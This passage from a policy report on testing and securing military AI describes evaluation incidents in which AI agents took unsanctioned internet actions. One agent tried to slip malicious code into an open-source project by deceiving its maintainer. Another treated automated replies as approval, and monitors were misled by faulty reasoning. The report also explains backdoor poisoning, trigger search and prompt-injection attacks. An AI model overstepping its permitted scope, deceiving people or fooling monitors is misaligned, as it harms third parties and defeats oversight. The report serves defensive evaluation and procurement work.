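That would be about 510 failures in 10,000 uses, instead of 10. More testing of the familiar kind hardly helps, as the last column of the table shows. A few hundred trials with the new nets would help the office much more.

Treating every untested input as a failure is pessimistic, since a model often handles unfamiliar inputs correctly. However, the Air Force program was wrong about three times in four when the sensor and the angle changed. If the army tool did equally badly on its untested 5%, its overall failure rate could still be as high as 3.8%. The main uncertainty is usually the 5% itself, because before fielding the office can only guess what share of wartime inputs will be unfamiliar.

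Conditions also keep changing after a system is fielded. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn of drift, a decline in performance over time that operators may be unable to detect. For example, the enemy may repaint its vehicles, a new drone may carry a different camera, or patrols may start writing their reports in a new format. Enemy units that the tool misses are also more likely to survive, so the mix of objects it encounters may gradually become harder to identify.

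People also behave differently in the field. During a test, someone checks each ranking against the right answer, but an analyst on a busy shift has no such answer and may come to trust the list. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports a common objection that decision-support systems can worsen automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion. A test of the model alone cannot measure this, so the office would have to test analysts and the tool together, preferably with some wrong rankings included.

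Wood and colleagues also explain why a good result for one military AI system is weak evidence about another. They note that the term covers facial recognition, swarm control, logistics software and platforms that combine several models. One of their examples is MetaConstellation, a product of the US software company Palantir that combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media. It uses image models for pictures, language models for text and other learned models for the remaining data, and it alerts users according to rules they set. The army tool is a smaller system of this type. Its image and language models could each pass their own tests, but the tool might still fail when a patrol report conflicts with a drone image, and only a test of the whole chain would show that.

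### Agents and the missing list of failures

Testers can use the 3/*n* bound only if they can recognise a failure. This is fairly easy with a ranking, since the tool produces one kind of output, but an agent produces a sequence of actions. Suppose the army upgrades its tool so that it can also request another drone pass, search other units' databases and add a stop to a patrol route. If the agent can choose from 20 actions at each step and takes 50 steps, it has 20^50 possible paths, or about 10^65. Agents that write their own commands have far more than 20 options. No test team can try all the paths or list in advance every one it would object to.

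A team that scores only the result may therefore miss the behaviour that matters most. If the agent found a hidden launcher by using another unit's access rights, the team would record a success. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A solved task is therefore poor evidence that the model solved it as the testers intended.

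### The 122 runs of July 2026

A week later AISI discovered a more serious incident, in which AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the exercise, in which seven models worked as agents on a cybersecurity challenge so that AISI could compare a new cyber range (a simulated network built for such tests) with an existing one. The unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs.

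| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance and that the margin had been narrow.

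AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not break out of their isolated environment by going online. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity, to measure the most the models could do. Nobody had told the agents to use the open internet only for the task, or to avoid deceiving people. AISI had previously been unsure whether models with alignment training needed such instructions.

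In some runs, a configuration mistake made the challenge look impossible to solve within its intended limits, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules. That cannot be the full explanation, because agents also exceeded the limits in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

The figure of 10 out of 122 is not a reliable failure rate, because the runs were not independent. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent, and later agents found and used material that it had left in public. A military unit running several agents on one network could have the same problem. The other five models had clean records, but they averaged only about nine runs each, and nine clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate of 28%.

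The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security staff detected it on 28 July, when a general monitoring system flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and they stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran. AISI is a specialist test body with a direct interest in dangerous behaviour, and it took up to three days to notice. A programme office testing an agent for usefulness might not have looked at the network traffic at all.

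### The simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI then built a test for this kind of behaviour. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios in which a model works on a difficult security challenge after earlier attempts have failed. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software that the target uses. Each scenario specified which systems the model was allowed to attack, and internet access appeared to be available by accident. The model actually had no network access, and a second AI model simulated the result of every command, so no action could affect anyone. The researchers ran each scenario five times, again with the cyber classifiers off.

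GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model not yet released to the public, completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5, which faced a smaller set of scenarios, did so in none. Some runs ended because the model ran out of steps, so longer runs might have produced higher figures.

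In a further experiment, Souly and colleagues took the 10 scenarios that had most often led to unsanctioned behaviour in early tests and added one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Completed attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. This is a large improvement for one sentence, and any programme office should include one like it. But even if the 49 runs were independent, the results would be consistent with a remaining rate of nearly 18% in those scenarios.

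Asking for permission did not work reliably either. In the same 10 scenarios under the original instructions, Astra asked its operator to approve a specific action in 82% of runs. No operator was present, and software replied with a standard message telling Astra to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs Astra treated this as approval, sometimes after noting in its written reasoning that the message was probably automated. A military agent that must seek approval needs an approval channel in which a generic reply does not count as approval.

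The main objection to these results is that Astra may have recognised that it was in a simulation. It often remarked in its reasoning that parts of the environment looked artificial, and it sometimes gave this as a reason for going ahead. If it acted only because it had correctly recognised a simulation, the 29.2% would overstate what it would do on a real network. Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the behaviour, but they note that Astra also attacked targets it had described as probably real, and that some of the flaws it claimed to find in the environment did not exist. For example, it called a 64-character string artificial because it had counted 63 characters. The attacks were outside the permitted scope whether or not Astra believed the environment was real.

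The researchers wrote the scenarios to resemble situations in which models had already misbehaved, so the scenarios were not a random sample of work. OpenAI tested the same two models on more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks, in simulation, and got the opposite ranking, with Astra receiving roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results may be correct, since Astra may behave better than its predecessor in ordinary programming but worse when a hard security task has already defeated several attempts. A ministry that knew only one of the results could therefore misjudge how Astra would behave in the other kind of work.

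### Whether a model's answers predict its actions

AISI's follow-up to the July incident gives strong evidence against relying on a model's answers about what it would do in place of such expensive tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious run in a simulation, starting from the model's own summary of its progress. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

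With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers let it continue the task instead, it kept attacking in every observed sample, even with all 16 additions. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested showed some gap between their answers and their actions, although for three of them the gap depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

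Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through a set of 100 simulated scenarios like those in the Astra study. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code in 60% of samples, while the newer Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. But the newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of its runs. The researchers therefore cannot say how much of the fall came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

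An agent may act differently in tests than in the field because it has detected that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) measured how well four models could distinguish evaluations from real use. In another experiment, AISI placed an open-source agent in an isolated environment. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was.

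### What carries over to military use

None of these studies tested a military system. Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence on whether their findings extend beyond cybersecurity challenges, and AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The percentages depend on the scenarios, the disabled filters and the difficulty of the tasks, so a ministry cannot apply them to its own programme. The original army tool can only put objects in order, so it could not have done any of this.

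The upgraded tool, an agent with access to databases and drone requests, could also pursue its task by a route that nobody approved. The studies show that current models sometimes do this without an attacker, a malicious instruction or a fault in the code. Military conditions may resemble AISI's more closely than a civilian customer's do, because a defence cyber unit may ask the supplier to remove filters that would obstruct lawful operations, give the agent a hard problem and let it run for a long time. Only tests on the unit's own tasks could show whether this leads to unsanctioned actions at a rate of 30% or one in a million.

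A ministry also cannot assume that a test is isolated from the real world. Anthropic reported four incidents in which a configuration mistake gave its Claude models access to the open internet during cybersecurity evaluations, although the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. An army could mislead an agent in the same way by telling it that an exercise is simulated while mistakenly connecting the exercise network to a live one.

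### Operating envelopes and independent tests

A programme office can reduce the consequences of poor prediction by restricting a tool to the conditions in which the office has tested it. The office lists those conditions in an operating envelope, along with what must happen outside them. For the army tool, the envelope might list the cameras, the range of heights and angles, the seasons and types of terrain, the languages of the reports and the version of the model. Software checks each input against this list and sends anything outside it to an analyst to sort by hand.

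If such a check caught nine in ten of the untested inputs in the earlier example, only 0.5% of inputs would reach the tool untested, and the overall bound would fall from 5.1% to about 0.6%. The check would still miss changes that nobody thought to list. Camera type and height are easy to check, but no field in the image file records that the enemy has started to park trucks inside barns. An envelope is harder to write for an agent, because the office has to limit the kinds of task and the available tools as well as the kinds of image.

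An independent test body can check whether the envelope is accurate. It should use images that neither the supplier nor the integrator has seen. AISI is a useful model in one respect, because it published a detailed account of an embarrassing incident of its own. The 3/*n* bound still applies, since independence does not increase the number of trials. Independence also gives little protection against behaviour that somebody has deliberately planted to stay hidden during tests, or against a minister with the power to waive the tests.

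Test results also go out of date quickly. AISI spent five months building its hardest simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Safety results can go out of date too. In the follow-up study, GPT-5.5 delivered no malicious code, but the main reason it recorded for stopping was that it had met or expected practical obstacles, which a more capable successor might overcome. AISI has also found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent can use changes its measured capability, so a test with a low limit may not show what an agent can do when it runs for days in the field.

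### Permissions, monitoring and staged fielding

Limits on an agent's permissions work even when prediction fails, provided that somebody enforces them outside the model. An instruction not to use other units' databases relies on the agent to comply. If the agent has no account on those databases, its reasoning about what is allowed matters much less. AISI now intends to require evaluators to justify internet access, which was previously standard in this kind of test. The office could give the army's agent read-only access that expires at the end of the shift, and let it draft drone requests that only a person can send.

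These limits cannot prevent harm through actions the agent is supposed to take. An agent that can only rank objects can still leave out the one that kills a patrol. Configuration mistakes can remove a limit without anyone noticing, as Anthropic's four incidents showed. According to Help Net Security, AISI has also warned that isolated environments may become less dependable as models get better at escaping them. Each permission the office removes also makes the agent less useful, so a unit under pressure will tend to ask for it back.

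Monitoring a system in use can catch some of the faults that tests missed. For the army tool, an analyst could open 20 randomly chosen objects each shift from the 360 below the cut-off. If a fault has pushed 30 important objects into that group, the first shift's sample has a better than 80% chance of including at least one of them. If the fault hides only one important object per shift, the chance is under 6%, and the analyst would need more than 50 shifts to have a 95% chance of finding one. Sampling is therefore slow to reveal rare faults, which may be more dangerous than common ones if they affect a single type of launcher.

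For agents, the office needs records of actions as well as results, and a monitor that can block an action before it takes effect. Some monitors also read the agent's written reasoning, but that reasoning can be unsound. In the July incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly gave invalid reasons for concluding that its target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of its own earlier incident, which found that the company's monitor would probably not have raised an alarm because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions appear acceptable. A monitor should therefore compare actions with the permitted scope and give little weight to the agent's explanation. Even a perfect alarm helps only if someone can shut the system down or return to an earlier version in time.

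Staged fielding limits how many people depend on the tool while evidence about it is still limited. At first, one unit might run the army tool alongside manual sorting, so that each ranking tests it on real field inputs. The tool would then support one unit, later a brigade, and eventually the whole army. The army can use the zero-failure bound to help decide how fast to expand. After *n* uses without a failure, a stage of *m* further uses could produce up to about 3*m*/*n* failures. That limit stays at about three if each stage has as many uses as all the failure-free use before it, but rises to about 30 if a stage has ten times as many.

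*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that testing before deployment is necessary but insufficient, and that control should depend mainly on staged deployment, live data from use, incident handling and repeated authorisation. Its evidence is an earlier Anthropic model, for which the company introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored use, because such a short review could not reproduce long tasks on a network. Anthropic could watch every run on its own systems, which an army with intermittent radio links often cannot do.

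Repeated authorisation would fit military practice fairly well. The office would approve the army tool for one model version, one theatre and perhaps six months, after which the approval would lapse unless someone presented fresh evidence. But stages completed in peacetime mostly test the tool in peacetime conditions, and exercises include only the surprises their planners thought of. Once fighting starts, the enemy can see which of its vehicles get attacked and change how it hides them. The first month of a war may therefore expose the tool to more untested inputs than all the earlier stages together.

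## Hijacking by an adversary

An enemy that hijacks the army tool can choose what the tool reports. It might move a decoy to the top of the ranking and a real launcher down to 300th place, and the list would still look ordinary to the analyst. Repainting vehicles can make the tool miss them, but it doesn't let the enemy choose what the tool reports in their place.

Unlike the unsanctioned actions in AISI's exercise, a hijacking needs an attacker, who has to reach some part of the system.

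| Route | What the attacker must reach | What the operator would notice | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered training data | Web pages, a contractor's examples or the army's own records, before training | Usually nothing until a particular input sets off the planted behaviour | Records of where each item came from |
| Compromised model or software component | The supplier's files, a software library or the delivery path | A failed signature check or odd network traffic; often nothing | Signed files, a register of approved versions, scanning |
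| Hostile text or images met in use | Anything the system reads or photographs | Strange results on a few inputs, with the rest normal | Separating orders from content; few permissions |
| Seizure of the command link | The radio channel, network or account that carries orders | Lost contact, or orders in the log that nobody sent | Authentication of every message |

Someone who tampers with a commercial model before delivery may affect every customer at once. An attack with hostile images requires much less access, because the enemy only has to put something in front of a drone's camera.

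### Tampered training data

Data poisoning means deliberately altering training examples to change how a model behaves. Some attackers may only want a worse model, but a backdoor is more useful for hijacking. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase, a date or a marking on a vehicle. Acceptance tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one.

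Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and their training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents were meant to plant a harmless behaviour, in which the model would write gibberish after a trigger phrase and otherwise behave normally.

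The researchers added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the resulting text. A rise of 50 means the text is noticeably degraded. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents did not work. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text for the largest models, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At 0.1%, a share used in earlier work, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

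The figure of 250 documents may not apply to other behaviours. Gibberish is easy to teach, whereas an enemy would want something specific, such as making the model rank one type of launcher low. Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviours need more documents. They also did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages in which a supplier makes a model helpful and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. In a related experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Many commercial models are also probably far larger than 13 billion parameters.

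The broader finding, that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, has held up in some harder cases. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. *SilentCall* (2026) extends the finding to an agent that gives the user a normal answer but, if the system date is in 2026, also sends out login credentials. In both cases, however, the researchers planted the behaviour during fine-tuning, with full control of the poisoned examples. Nobody has shown that 250 web pages could plant such behaviour in a large commercial model and that it would survive until delivery.

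The army tool's fine-tuning data may therefore be more exposed than the supplier's collection. It is much smaller, and an intruder could add to it with only one analyst's account or a job with the contractor that labels the images.

Provenance records limit the damage. For each image, the programme office would record the drone and camera, the time, the analyst who judged it and every later change. It would also store a hash, a short string computed from the file by a standard formula. Changing a single pixel changes the hash. If the army learned that an intruder had used one analyst's account for two weeks in March, the office could use these records to find the affected judgements, remove them and retrain the model. Otherwise, it would have to distrust the whole collection.

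These records cannot show that an item was misleading from the start. If the enemy parks decoy trucks in view of the drones for a month, the images will be authentic and the analysts' labels honest, but the tool will still learn the wrong lesson. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance supported by cyber agencies from eight countries, therefore recommends quarantining outside data on isolated systems and testing it before use. It also suggests training several models on different data and investigating when one disagrees with the rest, although this costs more and would not reveal poisoned data that all the datasets share.

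### Compromised models and software

A model reaches the army as a set of large files, along with dozens of software libraries. An attacker who gains access to these files can alter the weights or hide ordinary malicious code that runs when somebody loads the model. Guidance from NCSC New Zealand cites 2025 research that found malicious model files on popular sharing platforms, where security checks had failed to flag them. In 2024 attackers compromised a published AI library, and users who installed it also unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining software. The guidance does not indicate that the victims were armed forces, but military integrators often use public libraries too.

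Buying in the whole system makes such problems harder to find. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* gives the example of the Maven Smart System, which the US Army uses to analyse satellite and drone imagery. Palantir owns it and licenses it to the Army, and this reduces the Army's incentive to develop the skills to understand the system's risks.

A digital signature lets the cloud host detect whether a model file was altered during delivery. The supplier computes the hash of the file and signs it with a private key that only the supplier holds. The host recomputes the hash from the file it received and checks it against the signature, using the supplier's public key. If even one weight has changed, the check fails and the host refuses to load the file. The host should repeat the check every time it loads the model, because an intruder could replace the file after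 the first check.

A valid signature shows only that the file has not changed since the supplier signed it. If the supplier trained on poisoned data, the poisoned model will still pass the host's signature check. A thief with the supplier's private key can also sign any file. Signing does not address the legal claim that a supplier might sabotage its own model, since that supplier's signature would be genuine.

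Other measures cover some of the risks that signatures don't cover. File formats that store only weights cannot contain code that runs when the model is loaded. A register of approved versions keeps an authentic but untested version out of use. An AI bill of materials, which lists a model's components, data sources and known limitations, lets the programme office check whether a newly discovered flaw in a software library affects its tool. The office has to ask for this list in the contract.

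### Looking for planted behaviour

Signatures cannot reveal a backdoor inserted before signing, so a buyer has to look for it in the finished model. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran the TrojAI programme to develop software that would do this before deployment. By 2026, researchers had methods that worked well on backdoors they had planted themselves, mostly in fairly small models.

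A Microsoft scanner looks for backdoors without needing to know the trigger or the planted behaviour in advance. It identified 36 of 41 poisoned models with fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters. If the programme office believed there was a 1% chance that its model had a backdoor of this kind, a clean scan would lower that chance to roughly 0.12%, since the scanner missed about one in eight. That is a useful reduction, but the test provides little evidence about other kinds of backdoor or much larger models. The true false-alarm rate could also still be as high as 21%, because only 13 clean models were tested.

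Finding the trigger is harder. *ToxScreen* (2026) compares four methods on models with known backdoors. One method ranks candidate phrases by how often they set off the planted behaviour, and it found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked. The other three, which search by mathematical optimisation, never found the trigger and produced strings that made the model misbehave for unrelated reasons. The ranking method works only if the trigger is among its candidates, and an enemy could choose one that no tester would think of, such as the name of a village.

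Inspectors may be able to start an investigation without finding a backdoor's exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds inputs close to the trigger without setting it off. On a model with a trigger built around the word "deployment", the method's highest-ranked results were phrases about deploying, although none of them activated the backdoor. If an inspector found that a targeting model reacted oddly to phrases about one particular village, they could focus their search on inputs related to that village.

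Software can also check inputs while the tool is in use. *LoRAScan* (2026) is designed for adapters, small sets of extra weights that customers often use for fine-tuning. On a benchmark with 12,475 triggered inputs and as many clean ones, it rejected 98.5% of the triggered inputs and accepted 96.6% of the clean ones. The second figure matters more in practice. With a similar error rate, the army tool would wrongly reject about 14 of the 400 objects on a busy shift. If one input in 10,000 contained a trigger, there would be about 340 false alarms for every real one, and analysts would soon stop investigating alarms.

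A scan therefore lowers the probability of a backdoor but does not guarantee that a large commercial model is clean. Several of these methods also require access to the model's weights or internal activity, which suppliers of closed models rarely give customers. The programme office would need to negotiate that access or have the supplier run the scans under independent supervision. If a scan finds a backdoor, the office also needs a clean version of the model to restore.

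### Hostile text and images

An enemy who controls an AI model's input can manipulate its answer without tampering with the model. Researchers had shown this by 2014, and later work produced printed patterns that cause image models to overlook or misidentify objects. An analyst working from a ranked list might notice that a vehicle in plain view has a low rank, but only by looking below the cut-off.

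The bound of 3/*n* from clean trials is no use against this kind of attack, because the enemy searches for inputs that make the tool fail. Suppose one camouflage pattern in a thousand defeats the army tool. The failure rate in a test on random patterns would be about 0.1%, but the tool would fail on every launcher if the enemy found that pattern and painted it on all of them.

Text creates a different weakness because a language model receives the army's instructions and the patrol report as a single stream, and it can mistake part of the report for an instruction. Planting text for a model to mistake for an instruction is called prompt injection. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, gives the example of an email-monitoring agent that downloads malware after reading instructions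 an attacker hid in a phishing message. A planted sentence could only make the original army tool produce a bad ranking, but it could make the upgraded agent send a patrol to the wrong place.

Developers can start by giving the model an instruction hierarchy, so that the army's standing orders outrank any instructions in a document. They can also filter incoming text for suspicious instructions. Both measures help, but they depend on the model or filter being right every time.

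A firmer defence is to divide the work among separate roles, such as the "Reader", "Orchestrator" and "Actuator" that ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest. In the army's agent, the reader would read captured documents and patrol reports but have no tools. It would fill in a form with fixed fields for an object type from a list, a grid reference and a time, and ordinary software would check that each entry was valid. The form would have no field for a sentence ordering the agent to ignore rooftop antennas, and the orchestrator would plan from the form alone. The actuator could only draft a drone request.

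The enemy could still plant a false grid reference, because the form checks whether an entry is valid, not whether it is true. The fixed fields also discard useful detail, such as a patrol leader's remark that a farmer seemed unusually nervous. Adding a free-text box to preserve these remarks would reopen the route of attack that the form was meant to close.

Least privilege limits what a successful injection can do. Each component gets only the permissions it needs for its current task, and the system rechecks them at every action. ASD's ACSC and its partners illustrate the danger with a hypothetical procurement agent that has broad access to payments, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then sends requests through the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy", because a trusted program misuses its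 authority on behalf of someone who has none. The logs look normal, since every action appears under the agent's legitimate identity. To make an investigation possible, the army's agent should also record which document or message led to each request.

### The command link

A drone or remote sensor takes orders over a radio or network link. An attacker who jams the link only stops the army from using it, but one who seizes it can send orders that the system accepts as genuine. The army tool has a similar point of entry in the administrator account, which the integrator uses to change cut-offs and standing instructions. Anyone who steals the account's credentials can redirect the tool without exploiting any weakness in the model.

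Authentication is the main defence. The sender computes a code from the message, a secret key and a counter, and attaches it to the message. The receiver rejects messages with a wrong code, because they were forged or altered, and messages with an old counter, because they were recorded and replayed. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that each agent have its own keys and that both ends of a connection prove their identity. If a fleet shares one key, capturing a single drone may compromise all the others.

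Section 1522 of the US defence authorisation act for 2026 requires an annual report on the Pentagon's strategy for unified data links, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Common links make it easier for units to work together, but a flaw in a common standard would affect every unit that uses it.

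The best-known claim of a military hijacking concerns a drone that, as far as the public knows, had a conventional autopilot and no learned model. In December 2011 Iran displayed a largely intact US RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy reconnaissance aircraft. US officials acknowledged the loss, and President Obama said the United States had asked for the aircraft back.

Iran obtained a US RQ-170 surveillance drone in December 2011, but how it did so is disputed. An unnamed Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iranian specialists jammed the control link, forcing the aircraft to rely on its autopilot, and then sent false satellite-navigation signals that led it to land in Iran. US officials blamed a malfunction. In 2012 researchers at the University of Texas at Austin diverted a small civilian drone with false GPS signals, so the method the engineer described is plausible. But civilian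 GPS signals are unencrypted, and military receivers can use encrypted ones that are much harder to forge. The public evidence is consistent with either account.

Even on the Iranian account, the attackers cut the command link and deceived the aircraft's navigation, rather than taking over the link. More autonomy would not have prevented this, because a drone that can operate without a link depends even more on its sensors. The requirement should therefore specify what a system does when it loses contact, and how it checks its position against a second source that the enemy cannot easily fake. Recorders that survive the loss of contact would also help investigators distinguish an attack from a fault, if the army recovers the aircraft.

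### Red teams and SABER

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission. Its members look for the worst input they can find, whereas acceptance testing estimates average performance. In 2025, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, announced a programme to build such a team for battlefield AI. The programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that no well-developed capability existed to check fielded AI systems for these vulnerabilities.

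The programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), addresses a gap in the evidence. In most published attacks, researchers had full control of the data and could inspect the model. An enemy has neither advantage and must also cope with dust, distance and moving vehicles. DARPA's *SABER* page describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown" because nobody had demonstrated the theoretical attacks in operational settings. Laboratory success rates could therefore overstate the danger, but they could also understate it, because a real enemy can combine a printed pattern with jamming and a stolen password.

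Bastian wants the red team to attack the surroundings, sensors, data pipeline and communication links as well as the model. He told SIGNAL Media (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*) that security work had concentrated too much on the model and too little on the rest. SABER is to last 24 months, starting with four months of planning. The team then spends nine months on exercises with unmanned ground vehicles, repeats them with drones, and finishes with a short stage to write down tactics and procedures. The partners include US Cyber Command, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the operational test office whose staff Hegseth halved in 2025.

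So far, SABER's visible products are contracts. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists one award dated 1 February 2026. In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4m contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests, which should continue into 2028. Other commercial models will have replaced today's by then, so the team's methods may stay useful for longer than its findings. SABER concentrates on ground vehicles and aircraft, and leaves tools that read reports largely to others.

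### What the law and the agencies require

The 2026 authorisation act, which became law on 18 December 2025, addresses AI security in two main sections. Section 1512 gave the secretary of defense until 16 June 2026 to develop and implement a department-wide AI security policy. AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, reproduces the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The policy has to cover threats throughout a system's life, including model tampering, prompt injection and supply-chain attacks. The secretary also had to review current practice and report to the two armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The section does not require him to publish the policy or the report, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether the policy would have protected anything like the army tool.

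Section 1513 requires the secretary to create a security framework for contractors, covering data poisoning, tampering, theft and insider threats, and then write it into procurement rules, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems. Because the rules extend to companies that develop, deploy, store or host the department's AI, they could bind the supplier, the integrator and the cloud host. But Congress set a deadline only for a progress report, not for the framework, and told the secretary to weigh the security benefit against any slowing of AI development.

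Congress also wanted the framework to build on existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which defence contractors demonstrate their cyber security. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reports that on 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of that scheme, which was due to begin in November. This leaves the AI framework with a less settled foundation. Lawfare nevertheless says that the Pentagon and Congress appear to agree on the cyber security part of AI safety, because Hegseth's own definition of responsible AI includes secure use.

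Another provision covers more than cyber security. A team led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer must assess the department's major AI systems by 2028, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). The House Armed Services Committee has proposed a programme in the 2027 act for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department. This could help fill the gap in documented cases, at least for officials with access to the reports.

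The allied agencies' guidance is more specific than the legislation but is not binding. In May 2025 the NSA, the FBI and partner agencies issued advice on data security. The advice, available through IC3 (the FBI's internet crime centre), covers signatures, provenance records, poisoned data and drift. The NSA considers it especially relevant to system owners in the Department of Defense and the defence industry. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) page dates the supply-chain guidance to 6 March 2026, and the advice on agents followed in May.

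The May guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners, including the NSA, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, whose January strategy conflicts with this advice by calling for AI throughout the kill chain. A programme office could follow both by confining agents to logistics and paperwork and using narrower models near weapons, but not if it used the upgraded army tool, which reads text that the enemy may have written and helps decide where patrols go.

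## Recovering from programming errors

A programming error can do as much damage as an attack. Suppose the integrator updates the army tool, and a new line of code treats the drone's height as metres when the drone reports it in feet. The software then overestimates the size of everything in the picture by a factor of about 3.3. It measures a seven-metre truck as 23 metres long and ranks it among the farm buildings, so the analyst never opens it.

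### Six steps to recovery

To recover from a programming error, somebody has to notice the fault, find its cause, make the system safe in the meantime, fix the fault, retest the system and distribute the fix. Different parties carry out these steps, and every handover between them takes time. The analyst is the most likely person to notice that trucks are missing, but only the integrator can read the code, and the cloud host may have to install the fix.

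A unit that suspects the ranking is wrong can make the system safe by going back to sorting by hand, even before anyone has diagnosed the fault. A slow repair is then only an inconvenience to the army, whereas continuing to use the ranking would add to the damage every hour until the fault was fixed.

### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, a US Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time. The Patriots of 1991 and 2003 were conventional automated systems with no learned model. Recovery is easiest with this kind of system because engineers wrote its rules, so investigators can find the fault in the code.

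The computer counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would appear next, it had to convert that count into seconds by multiplying by 0.1. Binary notation cannot express 0.1 exactly, just as decimal notation cannot express one third, and the computer's registers had only 24 bits. GAO's figures fit a register that kept 23 binary places, presumably with the remaining bit for the sign. Since 0.1 × 2^23 = 838,860.8, the computer would have stored 838,860 and dropped the 0.8, losing 0.8/2^23, or about 0.000000095 seconds, for each tenth of a second counted.

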